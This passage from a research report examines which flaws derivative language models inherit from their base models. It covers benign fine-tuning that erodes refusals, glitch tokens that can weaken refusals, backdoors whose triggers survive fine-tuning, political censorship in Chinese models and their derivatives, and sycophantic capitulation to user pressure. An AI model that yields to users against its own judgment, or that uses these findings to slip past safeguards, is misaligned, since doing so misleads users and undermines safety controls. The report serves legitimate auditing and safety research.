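A further test used models that write simple children's stories. The models were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists and then trained to write them again. In one model, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, and 30 steps of retraining raised it to 56%. A control model, which had seen no twists in pretraining, also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The first model had evidently retained some of what it learned about twists in pretraining.

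These were tiny models, and higher learning rates altered their original abilities more. A newer study, *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026), found a similar pattern in models of ordinary size. It compared two eight-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, on recognizing malicious scripts. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, but both models descend from the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1.

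Fetterman traced the decision to particular attention heads, components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. Both models relied on the same head in the first layer and on a group of heads in layer 12. Intervening on four of the layer-12 heads cut Foundation-Sec's average margin in favor of "malicious" by about 81%. A head's position in its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect an independently trained model to use the same ones. The most likely explanation is that both models inherited the mechanism from the pretrained-only Llama, although Fetterman did not test that model.

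Security training did change how Foundation-Sec used the mechanism. The model relied on fewer heads, and its classifications depended more on particular command names. It was more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts (100% against 95.3% in one comparison). But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, Foundation-Sec classified 19 of 153 as harmless, while Llama flagged them all. Further training introduced this weakness, so it is not inherited by the definition used here, although the underlying mechanism probably is.

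### Reversion toward pretraining

If post-training is a thin layer over pretraining, further training might wear it away. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that it does, and call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because predicting the next token well is equivalent to compressing text well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so training favors whatever makes up most of the data. They prove, under certain assumptions, that when a model trained on two datasets is then trained on a little new data, its compression of the smaller dataset worsens faster than its compression of the larger one, by roughly the ratio of their sizes. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as post-training, the model would lose its fit to the post-training data about a thousand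 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. The experiments are therefore important to the case, and they are suggestive but indirect.

In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained the copies on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the later copy learned the earlier copy's answers more easily than the earlier copy learned the later one's, though in one comparison the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The later copies had already trained on the data that shaped the earlier ones, which may explain part of the difference.

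In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and then the decline leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the unsafe answers directly contradicted the earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning on a neutral subject would also move a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

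A developer may have suppressed a bad habit from pretraining without removing it. If someone else's fine-tuning then brings the habit back, the derivative could be more flawed than the chat model it came from.

### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Fine-tuning can quickly make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, which seems to conflict with the idea that it leaves most of the model unchanged. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can happen by accident. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a common dataset of everyday instructions and answers, and tested it on 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on deliberately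 harmful examples had a much larger effect.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, but did not test this. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests might no longer be able to tell them from harmless ones, or it might still tell them apart but comply anyway. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which happens. They fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

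They had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

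On this evidence, fine-tuning left the model's ability to recognize harm largely intact but weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on geometric grounds. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes the model toward refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

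Cao and colleagues' probes show that the information is present but don't show whether the model uses it, and the researchers make no claim about cause. With requests from unfamiliar sources, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so recognition of harm may also have weakened somewhat. The loss of refusals is still compatible with the wrapper hypothesis. Cao and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained-only models already distinguish harmful requests, so refusal may be a small addition to an ability learned in pretraining.

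### What makes a trait fragile or durable

The kind of fine-tuning data made a large difference in Cao and colleagues' experiment. For each dataset, they trained adapters for seven of the models, three times per model.

| Fine-tuning data | Content | Versions with weakened refusal, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
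| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

The formula for overlapping inputs, −*η* Σ *e*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*u*), suggests why. The product *x*ᵢ·*u* measures how much the new data overlap with the inputs on which the trait appears. Harmful requests are usually phrased as instructions, so they resemble Alpaca's prompts more than they resemble mathematics problems. The error *e*ᵢ determines how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the model. Alpaca's answers nearly always comply, so training on them reduces the error by making the model more likely to comply, whereas learning to solve equations requires little such change. If the model already gives the desired answer, the error is zero and nothing changes, however great the overlap. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the examples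 that diverge most from a safety-trained model's predictions do the most to undo its safety training.

Instruction data overlap more with harmful requests and also reward compliance more, so the table can't show which of the two matters more. The type of data alone doesn't determine the outcome either, since all three GSM8K versions with weakened refusal came from a single model, OLMo-2-13B. Qi and colleagues provide some separate evidence about the effect of rewarding compliance. When they mixed 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

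In experiments with deliberately harmful data, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning updates interfered directly with the directions in the model's activations that produce refusals, because the updates were not orthogonal to them. The paper concludes that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety.

The formula has no term for the amount of training that produced a trait. In a linear model, a weight is equally easy to move whether ten examples or ten million set it. The evidence that volume matters comes from larger networks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models remained largely ignorant of the subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it. Safeguards that developers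 add in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps. The comparison is imperfect because a filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to revive and must learn the subject from the beginning. Still, it suggests that undoing the effects of pretraining takes far more training than undoing those of post-training.

Post-training may also be fragile because its effects are narrow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. A change to either can disable a refusal without affecting much else.

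A flaw is therefore most likely to survive if the base model learned it in pretraining, the new data seldom involve it, and the model can do well on the new task without losing it. Defects involving rarely seen tokens meet all three conditions, and a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the new data meets at least the last two. A habit of refusing harmless requests is probably much less likely to survive, because it usually comes from post-training and ordinary instruction data train the model to answer. The same round of fine-tuning could thus stop a model from refusing harmless requests, weaken its refusals of dangerous ones, and leave a defect from pretraining untouched.

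## Tokenizer flaws

Makers of derivatives seldom replace the tokenizer, so a defect in how the base model splits text usually passes to the derivative unchanged.

### How developers build a tokenizer

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The developer collects sample text and treats it as a string of bytes, the 256 values computers use to store characters. A program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighboring units and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In English text it might join *t* and *h* early, then *th* and *e*. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

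The developer has to settle the vocabulary before pretraining because each token's number selects a row of the model's embedding matrix, and pretraining adjusts these rows together with the rest of the network. Each row is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each. Another tokenizer would number its tokens differently, so anyone who swapped one in would have to rebuild the rows.

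Keeping the tokenizer also keeps a derivative compatible with related models. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, and *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that the two need matching vocabularies.

### Tokens that pretraining misses

The sample text used to build a BPE tokenizer is often much smaller than the pretraining data and may come from different sources. A string can therefore be common enough in the sample to get a token but rarely appear in the pretraining data. The founding survey of this problem is *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024). Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model with public tokenizer data, to single files. One file repeated a long string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

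BPE also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitromeFan", a username, and "TheNitrome", one of the pieces from which BPE assembled it. The tokenizer completes the merge wherever the full name occurs, so the fragment almost never appears as a token in training.

Under-trained tokens are more common when a developer reuses someone else's tokenizer and pretrains on different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2 model, but 200 in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, two independent models that use GPT-2's tokenizer.

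### What training does to an unused row

A language model uses embeddings at its input and output. At the input, it looks up the embedding row for each token in the text. If token *i* never appears in the training text, its input row is never used, so its gradient is exactly zero. The row stays at its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the developer applies weight decay to it.

At the output, the model computes a vector *h* and gives each token *i* the score *u*ᵢ·*h*, where *u*ᵢ is the token's output row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

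*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ·*h*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ·*h*).

Training minimizes −log *p* for the token that comes next. The gradient for row *u*ᵢ is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*h*, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, each step changes the row by −*ηp*ᵢ*h*, which lowers its score on *h* by *ηp*ᵢ‖*h*‖². Training therefore pushes the output rows of all unused tokens in nearly the same direction, away from the vectors the model typically produces. The push fades as *p*ᵢ approaches zero.

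Zhang and colleagues found both effects in recent models. Thirteen of the 256 byte values can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. In all four models they examined, the input rows for exactly these 13 bytes still had about the same length as untrained rows. In Qwen3.8-27B that length is about 0.23, compared with a median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In another of the models, MiniCPM5-2B, 478 reserved tokens have input rows of exactly zero and identical output rows, as one would expect if those rows started out equal and received the same training updates.

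Some models, including Google's Gemma, tie the input and output embedding matrices, so the same row represents a token as input and as output. Training therefore changes even an unused token's row, but only to make the model less likely to output that token. When the token appears in a user's text, the model receives this row as its input.

Fine-tuning likewise barely changes a token's input embedding if the token is missing from the new data and the model's input and output embeddings are untied. If they are tied, the embedding may drift, but the model still doesn't learn what the token means from that data.

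### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo built their detection method on these updates. For models with untied matrices, they looked for unusually short input rows. For models with tied matrices, they averaged the output rows of tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows pointing in a similar direction. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. On OLMo, whose training data is public, the measurements correlated closely with how often each token occurred in training.

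| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

In most models, confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The Qwen figures are higher and may still be too low. In the 32B model, 83% of the tokens tested failed, so more failing tokens probably lay beyond the 2% cutoff.

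A model given such a token, often called a glitch token, may replace it with an unrelated word, deny that the two differ, or repeat itself endlessly. *Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek V3 and R1*, a LessWrong post, reports that DeepSeek's models often returned odd symbols, emojis or acronyms when asked to repeat "Nameeee". R1 occasionally treated it as the special token that ends its reasoning, and its output became confused.

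### Qwen's vocabulary came from OpenAI

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that Alibaba started Qwen's vocabulary with cl100k, which OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added Chinese and other words to reach about 152,000 tokens. Meta extended the same vocabulary for Llama 3, as did another Chinese developer, according to the *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024).

The sample text OpenAI chose for building its tokenizer led to the same defect in models from at least three other companies that reused the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that the token "ForCanBeConverted" was under-trained in Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and Stability AI's StableLM2. OpenAI's own models before GPT-4o also mishandled many tokens of this kind.

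Qwen and Llama contain none of OpenAI's weights, so this is not inheritance in the strict sense. Their developers copied a list of tokens and then failed to train some of them, which they could have avoided by pruning the list or adding suitable training text. The 2023 report predates Qwen3.8's 248,000-token vocabulary, so it does not show how much of cl100k remains in current Qwen models.

### Under-trained tokens in derivatives

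Few direct tests on derivatives exist, but they also suggest that derivatives inherit tokenizer flaws. Rakuten, a Japanese company, made Rakuten 7B by adding 16,000 tokens to Mistral 7B's vocabulary and pretraining the model further. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in it. Some, such as the fragment "febbra", are also under-trained in Mistral's own models, while others, such as a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University, are new. Extending the vocabulary apparently kept old defects and added more of the same type.

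They also tested Mistral's closed "medium" model, which a leaked early version suggests was a derivative of Llama 2 70B. The medium model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. The LessWrong post similarly reports that all of DeepSeek-V3's anomalous tokens carry over to R1, though its author searched only V3's vocabulary systematically.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *UTF*, which describes a method for proving who owns a model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer one sequence of under-trained tokens with another. The model still gave that answer after fine-tuning on each of four ordinary datasets, one of which had about 200,000 examples. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the tokens being rare in normal data, which fits the zero-gradient argument. But competing methods that didn't rely on such tokens also survived fine-tuning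 well, so rarity may not be the whole explanation.

Defective rows can also harm new tokens whose starting rows are copied from them. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) describes adding tokens to Llama 2 7B, copying their starting rows from existing byte tokens, and fine-tuning the model on a Japanese dataset of nine million examples. After 20,000 steps, the model produced no meaningful output. The paper suggests that some of the copied rows were severely under-trained, but it does not test this explanation.

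### How much harm glitch tokens do

Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend a lot on the definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and labeled a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 glitch tokens (11.9% of its vocabulary) and Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 (17.2%), about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Most of these tokens can't be strictly untrained, because a model receives each token as a single number and can use a word competently but still misspell it. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but only 15,878 glitch tokens, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine the count.

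The broader group still causes errors. Asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts, but when the researchers put a space after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and had the models answer questions about them, copy them and complete code containing them. Average accuracy was 45.2%, rising to 67.8% when the researchers split the same strings into better-known tokens. The sample gave every glitch token equal weight regardless of how often people use it, so these figures don't measure how often glitch tokens cause errors in ordinary use.

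Severely under-trained tokens seldom appear in ordinary conversation, so for most users of a derivative they are a curiosity. Software that processes code, usernames or database fields is more likely to encounter them. Glitch tokens are also a security risk because they can weaken a model's refusals. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* and reported it to nine AI providers.

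### Numbers, languages and chat formats

Derivatives also inherit how their base model splits numbers. Qwen3.8 uses one token per digit, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash groups up to three digits. 360Zhinao's developers chose single digits because they represent every number consistently, but this method uses more tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that digits make up 14.9% of Qwen3.8's tokens in mathematical writing. StableLM2's developers added digit splitting to OpenAI's vocabulary, so the vocabulary still contains multi-digit tokens that no text can produce.

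Differences between languages affect users more. If the vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer splits the character into its bytes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same samples of web text through three tokenizers. The token counts below are converted from their results.

| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 226 | 214 | 216 |
| Arabic | 171 | 170 | 500 |
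| Hebrew | 275 | 441 | 595 |
| Thai | 97 | 348 | 150 |
| Amharic | 526 | 885 | 893 |

*Tokens per 1,000 bytes of text. Scripts need different numbers of bytes per character, so the figures are comparable across a row but not down a column.*

A company that builds an Arabic assistant on MiniCPM5-2B will need nearly three times as many tokens for the same text as one that starts from Qwen3.8. Its model will be slower for its size and fit less text into its context window. Fine-tuning on Arabic may improve the answers, but it can't reduce the number of tokens. The byte tokens are mostly well trained, so the main drawbacks are extra computation and longer token sequences.

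Chat formats are easier to get wrong. Developers train a chat model on conversations with markers around each turn, and a derivative works best with the same format. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* guide lists successive formats, and the first two differ only in the spaces around some markers. Because a space can change the tokens, a derivative's maker who copies the wrong version feeds the model sequences unlike those it learned from. In that case the mistake is the maker's, but sometimes it is in the base model's published files.

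The Hugging Face tokenizer file for Mistral Small 3.1 contained the wrong rule for splitting text before the merges, so "The" in single quotation marks became "T" and "he". In *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, Mistral AI acknowledged that people who had fine-tuned the model with this file had used a broken tokenizer. It estimated that under 1% of tokens differed and expected fine-tuning to reduce the effect, though perhaps with somewhat worse performance and longer training. A corrected file is easy to distribute, and the third-party tool *Toke(n)icer* applies the correction to affected models by default. However, a derivative that has adapted to the faulty splits might perform slightly worse with the correct ones.

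### Repairing or replacing a vocabulary

The repair that seems simplest, deleting the merge that produces a glitch token, can break other tokens that depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from it. When Tang and colleagues deleted all the merges that produce glitch tokens, they fixed 40.7% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose.

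The GlitchPatch method replaces each glitch token, after the tokenizer has run, with whichever sequence of other tokens for the same text works best in tests, without changing the tokenizer's merges. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Building the replacement table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-center GPUs. The table fits only one set of weights, so the maker of each derivative would have to build a new one after fine-tuning.

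Other fixes change the model itself. In the same comparison, editing the embedding rows of glitch tokens fixed 58.4% of them, and a small adapter fixed 70.7%. Developers could also write text containing the neglected tokens and train their rows on it. Cai and colleagues needed only 6 to 26 minutes to teach 7B models their ownership sequences, but memorizing one sequence is far easier than learning how thousands of tokens are used in context.

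Replacing the whole vocabulary can remove unwanted tokens, suit the model to a new language and save memory. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens may take up more than 30% of the memory of a model with one billion parameters, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026). However, each new token needs a row in the model's embedding matrix. The transplantation method in the 2025 paper on orthogonal matching pursuit computes these rows without training, using a donor model that already has the new vocabulary. It approximates the donor's row for a new token as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for a few tokens that both models share, Σ *c*ⱼ*d*ⱼ. It then applies the same weights *c*ⱼ to the base model's rows for those shared tokens, *b*ⱼ, to get the new row, Σ *c*ⱼ*b*ⱼ.

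*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the method to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens. This removed about 68% of the embedding parameters. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but got worse at easier tests that depend on fluent language modeling.

Tied matrices, which models use for both input and output, also complicate transplants. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) describes overwriting input rows of Google's Gemma 3 4B with rows mapped from other models. Using the transplanted rows for output as well lowered accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, but keeping the original output rows requires storing a second matrix. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (2026) showed that a transplant can also bring in a flaw deliberately planted in the donor model.

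Transplanting a tokenizer without training therefore takes little compute but degrades the model's performance. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that replacing a tokenizer without losing performance takes extensive further pretraining, and that larger additions to a vocabulary need longer training. For many developers of derivatives, this training would bring back much of the expense they avoided by starting from a published model.

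## Which dispositions survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights that a model's dispositions depend on, so a derivative can keep part of a disposition, whereas it either keeps its base model's tokenizer or replaces it. The evidence differs from one disposition to the next. The most relevant studies cover political censorship and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion.

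### Political censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of them, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

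The models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which itself shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu therefore think that Chinese training text can't fully explain the refusals, and that companies were probably complying with government rules on AI content. They stress that their study is observational and doesn't establish this.

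Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test. They asked for help with the same lawful political activity, changing only whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution can't explain. In a broader comparison, the Chinese models' extra refusals were more concentrated in political requests than in other harmful ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.243).

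Neither study tested derivatives, and a derivative can inherit a refusal only if it comes from the model's weights rather than from a filter on the provider's servers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 of them, the service returned an error message or nothing, which looks like a filter. For another 72, the model's written reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Those omissions could come from the weights, but the researchers used DeepSeek's own service, so they couldn't rule out a filter there either. Liu and colleagues note that the China effect also appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the weights.

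### Whether censorship comes from pretraining or post-training

Political slant can enter a model during pretraining. In *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese state-coordinated media as a source of training text. According to Fortune (2026), they found more than three million such documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. They also found that several OpenAI and Anthropic models could reproduce distinctive phrases from this material, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A Llama derivative that repeats Beijing's phrasing in Chinese may therefore have learned it from Llama's pretraining data and need not descend from a Chinese model.

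Post-training appears to matter more for Qwen2.5. The evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026). Haselhorst, Flek and Mai fine-tuned the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the chat version's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compared this copy with the chat version on 518 groups of other prompts. If post-training had taught the chat version to treat some unusual subject differently, the copy would not have learned this from ordinary prompts, and the two models' activations would diverge on that subject.

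The group of prompts about sensitive Chinese politics diverged more than any other group, at four to five standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the pretrained-only and chat versions of Llama 2, the same group diverged less than the average. Something specific to Qwen's post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model processes these prompts.

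The signal was modest compared with deliberate backdoors, which researchers had trained into other models and which produced divergences of about 7 to 205 standard deviations on the same measure. A DeepSeek model showed less than two. The test measured activations instead of answers, so it doesn't show how many refusals post-training added. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that Alibaba installed the behavior on purpose.

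Still, the result fits the comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built from the same pretrained-only model but differ widely in how much they censor. A company worried about refusals could reduce the risk by starting from a pretrained-only Qwen model and doing its own post-training, though it might still inherit slanted descriptions from the pretraining text.

### Derivatives that kept the censorship

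The most direct reports on derivatives come from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen2.5. When they asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it identified itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." The researchers found similar patterns in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek.

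Abeja had no obvious reason to teach its model that Alibaba made it, so the model probably inherited that answer from Qwen. The evidence that derivatives inherit censorship is weaker. The researchers asked each model each question only three times, and they had no control, such as an unrelated model given Abeja's training. Their results also differed between Qwen generations. Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre but followed the official line on Tibet, while Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. A derivative's behavior may therefore depend on which Qwen model its maker chose.

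Refusing to answer and giving a slanted answer are separate problems. After DeepSeek's models became popular, some developers published versions with the refusals removed. Colville and colleagues report that these versions still gave answers that favored official positions.

### How completely R1 1776 lost its censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove its political censorship and published the result as R1 1776. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, the company says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human reviewers and AI judges, and that the model kept R1's reasoning ability.

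In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find subjects that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused to discuss. Perplexity had made this version from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, so its weights came from Meta and its censorship came at least partly from R1's answers. With its weights at 8 bits, the model refused ten groups of subjects that are sensitive in China, but at 16 bits it refused none of the ten.

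Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but was serving the 8-bit one to customers, who got the censored answers. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Quantization may have brought back the behavior that Perplexity had trained away because the retraining changed most weights by less than a rounding step. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. For example, if quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.001, a change from 0.0101 to 0.0103 disappears because both values round to 0.010. A few weights near a rounding boundary would instead jump by a full step, so the retraining would survive on average, but with a lot of added noise. Whatever the mechanism, the result suggests that Perplexity had suppressed the refusals without removing the model's ability to produce them.

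The starting point remains somewhat uncertain. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 70B model refused a wide range of China-related subjects, whereas Naseh and colleagues, testing the same family, found censorship in at most 0.30% of answers. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and counted a subject as refused if the model refused at least half of the requests about it, while Naseh and colleagues averaged over a fixed list of prompts. This difference in method may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

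Users have also complained about slant. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, iliang posted a transcript in which the model leaned toward Beijing's position when asked in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. This is one user's experience with one question, but it fits Colville and colleagues' observation that slant can remain after refusals stop.

Targeted retraining can therefore remove most refusals, at least at full precision. Researchers know much less about the more common case, in which a company fine-tunes a Chinese chat model on law or finance without considering censorship. A good test would apply the unrelated-base control to a Qwen chat model, using neutral training data and Pan and Xu's 145 questions.

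### Sycophancy in models with a shared base

The strongest evidence against broad inheritance concerns sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from early pretraining to the finished models in 30 open lineages. Some of the finished models shared a pretrained-only base, so the researchers could see what each had kept from the base and what it had acquired later.

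Each trial began with a short moral account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers then wrote the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. The user replied with an opposing opinion, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers ran each of the 240 accounts with both first verdicts.

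The main measure, capitulation, is the chance that a model changes its verdict after an opposing opinion, minus the chance that it does so after a neutral remark. The subtraction is necessary because models often change their verdicts even when no one has disagreed with them. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

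On average, sycophantic capitulation looks like something a derivative could inherit, because in most lineages it was present before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developer added instruction-style text late in pretraining, but in Apertus, a Swiss model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute difference between the pretrained-only model and the finished one was 0.11. Post-training usually adjusted the amount of capitulation instead of creating it.

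Huang and Cai got a different result when they looked at which questions made a model yield. Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. For example, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and Nous Research's Hermes-3 started from the same pretrained-only model. On the peanut account, Hermes-3's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion, while the Meta model's chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

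### Predicting a model's weak points

To measure this across all the questions, Huang and Cai tried to predict a finished model's weak points from an earlier checkpoint or a sibling. They first made a prediction using only the other model's answers without pressure, because some questions are unstable for both models regardless of what the user says. They then added the effect of pressure on the other model's answer to each question, and calculated

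*I* = 1 − *E*₂/*E*₁,

where *E*₁ is the squared error of the first prediction and *E*₂ that of the second, both on questions left out of the fitting. If the other model's weak points add nothing, *I* is about 0. If they remove all the remaining error, *I* is 1.

For six finished models with siblings, the pretrained-only base never scored above 0.15 for yielding to an opposing opinion, and the best sibling never scored above 0.44. Each finished model's own checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98 after preference training, in which a developer trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Supervised fine-tuning usually established part of the pattern, and preference training established most of the rest. Results for 240 factual claims were similar.

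Huang and Cai identified the 48 of 240 questions on which pressure had the most effect for Tülu-3 70B, which the Allen Institute built on Llama. A list made from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint included 90% of them. A list made from a sibling model included 50%, compared with about 20% for random guessing. An auditor who tested only the sibling would miss about half of the questions most affected by pressure.

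This result shows that the simple retention rate doesn't measure whether a derivative yields on the same questions as its base model. If both yield on 40% of questions, the rate is 100%, even if the two sets of questions barely overlap. To find out whether a derivative inherited specific weak points, researchers have to compare answers question by question.

### How far the sycophancy result reaches

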